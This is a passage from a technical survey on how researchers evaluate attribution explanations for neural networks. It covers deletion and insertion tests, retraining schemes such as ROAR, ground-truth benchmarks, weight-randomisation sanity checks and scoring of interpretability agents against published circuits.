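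The result depends only on how the attribution ranks the pixels. The tests are therefore suited to checking whether an attribution ranks features correctly, but they can't show whether its values are the right size.

### An example with four regions

Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "heron", and the program divides the photograph into four regions of equal size: head, body, branch and sky. Explanation A ranks them in that order, and explanation B ranks them in the reverse order.

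| Regions deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, A's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability, B's order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To compute the area, the program averages each pair of neighbouring values, multiplies by the width of the step (0.25) and adds up the results:

A: 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30

B: 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.15) = 0.525

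A has the smaller area, so it is better. If the insertion test uses the same replacement, it needs no further runs, because restoring regions in A's order produces the same images as deleting them in B's order, in reverse. A therefore scores 0.525 on insertion and B scores 0.30. Larger is better on this test, so A is better again.

In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) worked out what a random order would score. If each region contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the average score over random orders would be the area under a straight line from the first value to the last, which here is 0.5. By that standard, B is slightly worse than chance. But in this example, a region's contribution depends on which others are present. Deleting the head from the full photograph lowers the prediction by 0.5, whereas adding it to an empty one raises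 the prediction by only 0.1. Finding the true baseline would therefore require a program to average the scores of all 24 possible orders.

The same interactions between features affect which order is best. Hama and colleagues show that ranking features by Shapley value gives the best possible area for models such as logistic regression, which pass a weighted sum through an increasing function. For other models, a ranking can match the Shapley values exactly and still score worse on these tests than a different ranking.

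### Tests with the same name and different settings

Recent papers still report deletion and insertion, but their tests differ. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred image for both. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies the tests to a model that answers in text about images, and reports results after 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels instead of the area under the curve.

| Work | Deletion replaces pixels with | Insertion starts from | Output |
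|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | A constant value | A blurred copy | Class probability |
| *FRInGe* | A blurred copy | A blurred copy | Class probability |
| *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* | A heavily blurred copy | A blurred copy | Class score |
| *Saliency-R1* | Blank pixels | A blank canvas | Rescaled log-likelihood of the answer |

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same methods. In the original experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and LIME scored 0.122. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, tested both methods on a classifier with the same architecture and got 0.114 and 0.186. RISE scored better both times, but its lead was about five times as large in the second study.

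### What replaces a removed part

The model needs a value for every pixel, so removed pixels need replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred canvas for insertion but don't use blur for deletion. On a plain canvas, the classifier may mistake an oval patch with sharp edges for a balloon, and blurring the canvas makes this less likely. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can infer the details of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

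Replacing pixels with a constant colour has its own bias, against objects close to that colour. Replacing a dark pixel with black hardly changes it, so a test that uses black gives little credit to an explanation that highlights a black dog. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that explanations designed to do well on such a test often leave out important dark objects.

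*Back to the Baseline* gives evidence that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends on what replaces the removed parts of the image. It tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with 11 replacements, including noise, single colours and local averages.

The problem occurs even in a model that is a weighted sum. Suppose one feature has a weight of 5 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 1. Setting each to zero in turn lowers the output by 0.5 and 1 respectively, so the second feature matters more. But if the same amount of noise is added to each instead, the first feature changes the output five times as much as the second. *Back to the Baseline* proves that in such models, methods that multiply a feature's weight by its value get the best deletion score when the replacement is zero, while methods that report the weight alone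 do best when the replacement is added noise. Both kinds of method describe the model correctly, but they measure different things.

A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but this can restore the evidence that was deleted. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly ranks the snow first. The program deletes the snow, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The probability of "husky" stays high, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

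### How large the parts are

The program can remove single pixels, square blocks or whole segments. Hama and colleagues describe a 2016 test that replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise and stopped after 100 blocks, about a sixth of the photograph.

The shape of the removed area can matter more than whether the explanation is right. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing parts of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle of the same total area. They then trained a new classifier on the damaged photographs and measured its accuracy.

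| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

Random pixels and random rectangles are both chosen without any information about the classifier, yet the rectangle looks like a far better explanation because removing it makes accuracy fall much faster. When scattered pixels are missing, their neighbours still show roughly what was there, whereas a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head. An explanation that highlights compact areas should therefore have to outperform random rectangles as well as random pixels. One that reduced accuracy to 70% when 10% of the pixels were removed would outperform the random pixels but not the rectangle.

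Removing scattered pixels can lower a classifier's output more when the classifier isn't retrained. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random ranking in a comparison of attribution methods and found that the output falls partly because isolated missing pixels make the image unusual, regardless of what information those pixels carried.

The effect of the replacement also depends on the size of the parts. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered segments of photographs with either one fixed colour or each segment's own average colour. The average colour hid less from the model, and the difference grew as the segments got smaller, since a small segment is often nearly uniform in colour.

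The point at which a test stops can also affect which method scores best. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) lists studies that stopped after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Integrated Gradients is a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as the image fades in from blank. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), it produced the fastest initial fall in the prediction of the three methods compared but then stalled, so a test that stopped early would favour it.

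### Which output the program watches

Most versions measure the change in a probability, but others measure the change in the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Suppose a model gives a photograph raw scores of 5 for "sheep" and 3 for "cow", which makes the probability of "sheep" 0.88. Deleting the grass lowers both scores by 2, so the probability stays the same. Deleting the fleece lowers only the score for "sheep", by 1, so the probability falls to 0.73. An explanation that ranks the grass first therefore does better if the metric uses the raw score, while one that ranks the fleece first does better if it uses the probability.

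| Ranked first | Raw score for "sheep" | Area | Probability of "sheep" | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5, 3, 2 | 3.25 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Fleece | 5, 4, 2 | 3.75 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.77 |

The explanation that names the grass ranks higher by raw score, but the one that names the fleece ranks higher by probability. Grass is evidence for both animals, so it raises the score for "sheep" without helping the model tell a sheep from a cow. The probability is the better measure for explaining why the model answered "sheep" and not "cow".

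For models that locate objects, tracking the predicted class isn't enough. If a photograph contains two zebras and the explanation concerns the one on the left, the model may still detect a zebra after the program deletes that one. *D-Deletion*, a variant described in *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), instead tracks the score of the box that the model drew around the object in question.

### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

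Novello and colleagues compared RISE with their own method, which measures the statistical dependence of the output on whether each patch of the image is visible. Their method did better than RISE on deletion and worse on insertion for all four classifiers they tested. On one classifier, their method scored 0.105 on deletion, where lower is better, and RISE scored 0.114. On insertion, where higher is better, their method scored 0.481 and RISE scored 0.554.

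They suggest that the difference arises because their own heat maps were sharp and those from RISE were more spread out. Deletion starts from a complete photograph, so a map scores well if it picks out one vital spot. Insertion starts from almost nothing, and one spot may not be enough, so a map does better if it also includes secondary evidence. For example, covering a heron's head might stop a classifier from recognising the bird, but the classifier might also fail if shown only the head on a blurred canvas.

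Hama and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which changing a few carefully chosen pixels can sometimes reverse a classification, but recovering the classification from a blurred image takes many pixels. Both results are correct, even though the output appears to depend on few pixels in the first test and many in the second.

### Whether the drop reflects the damage

The main objection to all these tests is that removal creates out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs may make unreliable predictions for one with a grey hole in it. If the predicted probability falls, the cause could be the loss of important evidence or the hole itself.

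Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact photographs to 0.5% on these. A new classifier trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

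*Back to the Baseline* found that the problem affects the two tests differently. It measured the distance from each altered image to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion rankings also changed much less than deletion rankings when the replacement changed. The paper's explanation is that insertion mainly rewards whichever method produces images close to the training data in the fewest steps, so this stability doesn't show that insertion is the more trustworthy test.

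A replacement should remove information and keep the image familiar, but the paper found that existing replacements that do better at one do worse at the other. Even when an image consists entirely of the replacement, the classifier often predicts some class with confidence. The paper proposes computing an artificial image that produces almost no activity in the network's last hidden layer, and taking replacement pixels from it. This balanced the two goals better than the 11 standard replacements. However, the artificial image differs for each network, so a comparison between two networks would no longer use the same replacement.

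### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It computes an attribution for every photograph in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked pixels in all of them, and trains a new classifier from scratch. If the new classifier is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels were important. The drop should not be due merely to the photographs being altered, because the new classifier was trained on photographs altered in the same way.

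Several popular methods did poorly. Integrated Gradients and two other methods that use the model's sensitivity to each pixel did no better than random rankings, and only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates did clearly better. The experiment also took a lot of computation, because testing 18 methods at five levels of removal on three collections of photographs, with five repeats, required training 1,350 networks.

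More seriously, ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the removed input was uninformative. If reviews that contain "dull" usually also contain "boring", a classifier might rely only on "dull". When ROAR deletes "dull" from every review and trains a new classifier, the new one learns to use "boring" and accuracy hardly falls. ROAR then gives a poor score to an attribution that correctly identified "dull" as important.

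The artificial test that Hooker and colleagues used to support ROAR has a similar weakness. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a false alarm. With retraining, it held until they began to remove the informative features. But all 16 features shared a common noise term. A model fitted to such data uses the uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it, much as a second microphone can help to remove background hum. The early drop in accuracy without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on these features, even though, as ROAR showed, they held no information about the answer.

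Song and colleagues use this difference to prove that ROAR can score an attribution that reflects the data higher than one that reflects the model. In their example, an image has two pixels and the correct label depends only on the first. An attribution that accurately identifies which pixel a model uses will sometimes select the second. Removing that pixel leaves the label easy to learn, so the attribution scores poorly. A rule that always selects the first pixel, regardless of the model, scores better.

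A 2026 version of the same study shows this problem in practice. Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the classifier, yet when Song and colleagues blurred heat maps before running ROAR, the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its own method caught up with two rivals after smoothing. Before any extra blurring, the smoothness of the heat maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. ROAR rankings may therefore largely reflect smoothness, and Song and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside ROAR scores.

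### ROAD and the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the shape of the removed area. If a heat map highlights a bird exactly and the program paints that area grey, the classifier may still recognise the species by its outline. Accuracy then stays high, and a good explanation gets a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a classifier on the outlines alone, and found that they held almost as much information about the class as the altered photographs did.

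The paper's alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise, so that the edge of the hole is harder to detect. This reduces the leak, but smooth maps still score better. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more than with ROAR.

### Getting the model used to missing parts

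*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods using one copy of the original model, instead of training a new model for each method. It briefly trains this copy further on inputs with random parts missing. Since the missing parts don't depend on any explanation, their shapes can't reveal the class. It then removes a random selection of the features that an explanation ranks highest, but never a larger share of the input than was missing in training.

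To check this procedure, they replaced between 0% and 100% of each good explanation with noise, producing six versions in a known order of quality. The results below are for one set of heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's inner layers. A score of 1 means that a test recovered the correct order, and −1 means that it reversed the order.

| Test | CIFAR-100 photographs | Tiny ImageNet photographs |
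|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no further training | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR gave noisier explanations better scores. F-Fidelity did best, although it still made mistakes. The extra training wasn't always necessary, since partial removal without it did just as well on Tiny ImageNet. On film-review sentences, even plain removal ranked the explanations correctly. All four tests ranked the explanations for photographs correctly when they removed the least important features first and kept the rest. Zheng and colleagues provide good evidence against plain removal of the top features in images, but not against removal tests in general.

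F-Fidelity still scores explanations on an altered copy, which may rely on different features from the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem for text by giving the extra training to the model that people will use. The paper trained a language model on inputs with some words masked, and the model performed no worse on any of 16 datasets. Masked inputs then resembled its training data, so the paper could test explanations on the model itself. This is the best answer to the objection for anyone who controls the training, but an auditor examining a finished model can't use it.

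### Generated replacements for text

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so some researchers replace it with a word suggested by a language model. Input Marginalization, an attribution method, measures a word's importance by replacing it with likely alternatives from BERT, an early language model, and recording the average change in the classifier's output. It beat simpler methods in the original paper's experiments.

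Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, traced this result to the metric, which also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. They added a simple method that measures a word's importance by deleting it, then scored both methods twice, once by deleting words and once by replacing them. Lower areas are better.

| Dataset | Metric removes words by | Input Marginalization | Simple deletion method |
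|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deleting them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replacing them with BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Pairs of sentences | Deleting them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Pairs of sentences | Replacing them with BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method won when the metric removed words the way that method did. Pham and colleagues used ROAR as a more neutral test, and there Input Marginalization was never significantly better and was significantly worse in one case.

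Pham and colleagues also found a flaw that no classifier could correct. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts with near certainty that the missing word before "air" is "hot". The replacement is therefore nearly always the original word, so the classifier's output doesn't change and "hot" gets an importance near zero. Its importance stayed near zero when they gave the classifier's final layer random weights. A perfect language model would have the same problem, because it too would restore any word that the context makes obvious. The snow behind the husky is an example of the same problem in an image.

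Realistic replacements helped in one case, LIME, which removes about half the words at a time and so leaves little of a sentence intact. Filling the gaps with BERT consistently improved LIME's results under several versions of ROAR, though not its agreement with words people had marked as important. Generated text may be more useful when the alternative is a badly broken sentence than when only one word is missing.

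The bias is strongest when a method is trained to score well on the test itself. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce heat maps that do well on deletion and insertion. Yoshikawa and Iwata adjust the classifier so that existing explanation methods score better on it. That may make the classifier easier to explain, but the improved scores don't apply to the original classifier. In both cases, a fair comparison needs a test that removes parts of the input in a different way.

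### Small changes instead of removal

Hsieh and colleagues avoid choosing a replacement by searching for the smallest change to the top-ranked features that makes the model predict a different class, and then for the smallest such change to all the other features. If the explanation is good, the top features should need only a small change and the others a large one.

This removes the bias against dark pixels, since no pixels have to be turned black. But finding the smallest change exactly is impractical for a large network, so the program uses a search that may miss it. A weak search makes features look less important than they are. The changes are also designed to mislead the model, and even when they are too small for a person to notice, they may make the image as unlike the training data as greying out part of it would.

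## Testing explanations against a known right answer

In a removal test, researchers alter a model's inputs and infer which features mattered from how its behavior changes, but that change can have several causes. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the data or the model themselves, so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They then score each method's explanations against the correct one, which most papers call the "ground truth".

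### A planted word, from construction to score

Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 neutral sentences "yes" or "no" at random. She inserts the word "teapot" at a random position in every "yes" sentence, and some other random word in every "no" sentence so that length doesn't predict the label. She trains a model on most of the sentences, and it labels nearly all the rest correctly. Nothing else in the data predicts the label, so the model must rely on "teapot", and that is the word an explanation should identify in every "yes" sentence.

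She then runs two attribution methods on the sentence "Trains teapot leave from here".

| Method | Trains | teapot | leave | from | here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the score is the share of attribution on the planted word, A gets 0.60 and B gets 0.30. B is slightly above the 0.20 that an even spread over the five words would get. If only the top-ranked word counts, A gets 1 and B gets 0. The researcher repeats this on a few hundred sentences and averages the scores.

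The answer key is reliable only if the sentences are chosen carefully. If the "yes" sentences had come from recipes and the "no" sentences from news reports, the model could have used the topic to tell them apart, and an explanation that correctly named "oven" would have lost marks. The key also doesn't help with "no" sentences, because the evidence there is the absence of a word.

### Planted shapes and cartoon birds

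*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses small grey images with shapes planted in noisy backgrounds. The shapes are a T and an L, each made of four blocks like a Tetris piece. In most versions, the model has to tell which one is present. In the simplest version, the T is always near the top left and the L near the bottom right. In a harder one, the shapes move and rotate. The answer key is the set of pixels the shape covers. For the simplest version, it includes both corners, because an empty corner is as informative as a full one.

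This key comes from the data, so it lists everything a model could use, which may be more than the model does use. For example, a model could classify every image correctly using only one corner. Clark and colleagues therefore include the share of attribution that falls on key pixels, a score that doesn't penalise omissions. They also measure how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the key, so that a near miss is penalised less than a distant one.

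Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods and found that none was best overall. On moving shapes with smooth backgrounds, nearly all the methods scored worse than a simple edge detector, which uses only the image and not the model. They acknowledge that the shapes in this version were unusually conspicuous. But the result shows that a method can score well on a planted shape by finding the shape, without explaining anything about the model.

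*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) takes the answer key from the trained model instead. The pictures show 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To make the key for a picture, a program removes one part at a time and records how much the model's score for the species drops. An explanation does well if it ranks the parts in order of these drops. This is a removal test, but the altered pictures are not out-of-distribution because the training pictures included birds with missing parts.

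Removing parts one at a time assumes that each part contributes separately, but Hesse and colleagues point out that this may not be true of a real model. They also score explanations against sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. Suppose the beak and tail together are enough, and so are the wings and feet. An explanation that names the beak and wings scores 0.5 because it includes half of each set. An explanation that names all five parts would score 1, so they use another score to penalise explanations that include unimportant parts.

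Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. The methods were generally good at finding which parts mattered, but all were weak at ranking those parts. One possible reason is that a single number per part is too simple a description of the model.

### Functions and models written for the purpose

A researcher can also write the model by hand, so its behaviour is known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. In one network, a feature can cancel the effect of another. Their example is a normal temperature, which usually suggests low risk but means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

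Even with a handwritten network, researchers have to decide what counts as the correct attribution. Lee and colleagues set features to a reference value, usually zero, and recorded the change in output. Their correct attributions therefore depend on the choice of reference value, just as the results of removal tests do.

The benchmark has exposed a software fault. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, should have given no importance to features that could not affect a classifier written by hand. Instead it had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum, a widely used software library, applied in the wrong place. Correcting this brought the error to zero. With an ordinary model, it would have been hard to tell whether the method, the software or the model caused the strange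 attributions.

Other benchmarks test explanations written in words. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) concerns systems that label parts of neural networks with readable descriptions. According to MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, the benchmark contains functions that resemble computations inside trained networks, together with descriptions of what they do. Some are synthetic neurons that respond to particular concepts. An explanation system experiments on a function and describes it, and the supplied description serves as the correct answer. The test assumes that parts of real networks have functions as well defined as the ones people wrote for the benchmark.

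Planted features can also test sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers hope will split a model's internal numbers into recognisable concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by adding together a few features at a time from a set of 3,200. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the number usually active. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in real models, three of four popular designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features. The experiment assumes the theory behind sparse autoencoders, that activations are sums of a few separate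 features.

### Scrambling the model

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained model, but researchers can still say how a correct one should behave. If they replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, its explanations should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised an image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

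Randomizing the classifier's weights substantially changed the maps of its sensitivity to each pixel, as well as the maps from Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces sensitivity back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even after every layer had random weights. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such a method can't help find faults in a model.

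Integrated Gradients looked much less sensitive to the model when the comparison between maps ignored the signs of the attributions. The pixels with large attributions stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been scrambled, but the signs almost immediately became unrelated to those in the original map.

Later work raised three objections to the test:

- **It rewards noise.** Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that unrelated random maps get close to the best possible score on a common measure of similarity. A noisy method can therefore do better than a clear one.
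- **Scrambling leaves part of the model intact.** If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers will make the model use it. Some networks also have connections that bypass the scrambled layer. In these cases, an accurate explanation should stay partly the same.
- **The result depends on the task.** *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. If an image contains a single object, maps of a trained and a random model may both highlight it, so their similarity reveals little.

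Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat Integrated Gradients and plain sensitivity maps in a removal test. They agree that explanations should depend on the model's weights, but they reject the weight randomization test as a way to rank methods. That test is still useful for finding methods that barely respond to the model, provided the task has more than one feature that an explanation could plausibly highlight.

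*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to language models, training sparse autoencoders on both trained and randomised models. A language model described what activated each feature, and the score measured how well a language model could use that description to recognise the words that activated the feature. Among larger models, randomised ones often scored about as well as trained ones. Many of the randomised models' features responded to a single word, which is easy to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything, even when the description is accurate.

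Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing features produces precise changes in the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

### Features that help without being related to the answer

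A suppressor variable is a feature that improves a model's predictions but has no statistical relationship to the answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives an example with two features. The first, x₁, is the signal z plus some noise. The second, x₂, is the noise alone. The answer depends only on z, which a model can recover by subtraction:

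output = x₁ − x₂ = z

Here are four invented cases:

| Correct answer (z) | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

By itself, x₂ is useless, because 3 and −3 each occur once with each answer. But no single cut-off on x₁ gets all four cases right, whereas the difference x₁ − x₂ does. With zero as the reference, the Shapley values are x₁ and −x₂. In the second case they are −2 and +3, so the attribution credits the positive output to x₂, which on its own is unrelated to the answer.

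Clark and colleagues consider it an error to attribute importance to a suppressor, because they count a feature as important only if it is related to the answer, statistically or by construction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that experts can't easily use such attributions to check a model against what they know, since a suppressor may look irrelevant to them. A counterfactual might also recommend changing a suppressor, which would alter the model's output without affecting the real outcome.

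However, x₂ belongs in the explanation under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, because the model uses it. If the sensor that measures x₂ failed and returned zero, the output in the second case would fall from +1 to −2, which an engineer would need to know. A key based on the effects of removal, like the one in *FunnyBirds*, would include x₂, while a key built like the one in *XAI-TRIS* would leave it out.

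The disagreement affects how to read the *XAI-TRIS* results. When the background noise is smooth, a model can use the pixels beside a shape to estimate the noise underneath it and subtract it. In most cases, explanation methods scored lower on these images than on images where the noise is unrelated from pixel to pixel. The lower scores indicate a failure if an explanation is supposed to find features related to the answer, but the explanations may be accurate if they are supposed to show what the model used. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found similarly poor scores with simpler models and the same definition of importance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) still uses that definition to test methods on *XAI-TRIS* and on brain scans with artificial lesions.

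### Boxes and highlights drawn by people

Some evaluations treat human annotations as the right answer, such as an outline around an object or the words a reader marked in a review. These annotations show what matters to people, but the model may use something else, such as the background of the image.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two datasets of shapes on textured backgrounds. In one, each shape appeared equally often on every background. In the other, certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds. The researchers trained the same kind of image classifier on each dataset and measured how much of the attribution fell inside the shape. Three attribution methods scored 94% to 96% with balanced backgrounds but only 50% to 53% with unbalanced ones, because the second classifier had learned to use the background. Anyone who treated the shape's outline as the right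 answer when testing faithfulness would have wrongly blamed the attribution methods for the lower scores.

A vision transformer, a different type of classifier, scored only about 70% even with balanced backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that its design makes it less likely to concentrate on one area. The outline can't show whether the transformer used the background or the attributions were wrong. Agreement with human marks therefore measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only when the data rule out other cues and someone has checked that the model learned the intended one.

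### Published explanations as an answer key

Experts' published findings about a model may be a better answer key than quick annotations, because they rest on experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested this on circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that together perform a task. Most of the components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. The study took six circuits from earlier papers and asked an AI agent to work out what each component did.

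| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Complete a date range with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Say what a box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

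The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. It could see which words a head attended to, translate a component's output into likely next words, and replace a component's activity with its activity on another prompt. It proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles. In a simpler system, Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote an explanation in one step.

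The judge was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5. It matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit, and the explanation counted as correct if the match was right. A separate score, which didn't use the judge, compared the agent's groups with the published groups. Both systems did fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. The agent did no better overall than the one-step system.

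Some of the published answers turned out to be doubtful. One paper had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may describe part of what the head does, but an agent that rejected it would have lost marks.

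They found a similar problem in the circuit that tracks the contents of boxes. The original paper described a group of 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but this single description hid differences among them. One head attended most to the correct object in 90% of 500 examples, and another did so in only 2%.

The language models could also recall some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit for naming a recipient, it listed individual heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude didn't recognise the box task, but it guessed a mechanism much like the published one. The agent's explanations gave little sign of this recall. Claude never mentioned recognising the recipient task, most explanations used different terms from the paper, and they still contained mistakes.

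Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the experimental results to test how much the systems relied on memory. Scores changed little until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. A system that only recited the paper would have been unaffected, so memory alone can't explain the performance. Below that level, the systems may have recalled the answer or worked it out despite the scrambled results.

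Comparison with published answers also doesn't measure the quality of the research. The agent wrote new prompts to test its ideas, which the one-step system could not do, but the two scored the same if they reached the same conclusion.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. The test swaps the weights that determine where each head looks, then separately those that determine what it writes, and averages the two effects. This gives a distance between every pair of heads. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest, which the silhouette score measures for each head:

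silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is the head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The results below are averages over all heads in a circuit and, for the two AI systems, over repeated runs as well.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-step system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
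| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on all five tasks, so the test scores carry some information about the quality of a grouping. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones, except on the Pythia circuit, where there was almost no relationship. But the test scores only the groups, so a system could group the heads correctly, describe every group wrongly, and still get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

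### Whether success on planted cases transfers

Researchers mostly want to explain ordinary models, for which the right explanation isn't known. They therefore can't check directly whether the method that works best on planted cases also works best on ordinary models. Public leaderboards that score methods against known answers have the same limitation. The closest evidence comes from making the planted cases gradually more realistic.

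Lee and colleagues ran the same methods on networks written by hand and on networks trained to do the same tasks. The table shows the average error on the task in which one feature can cancel another.

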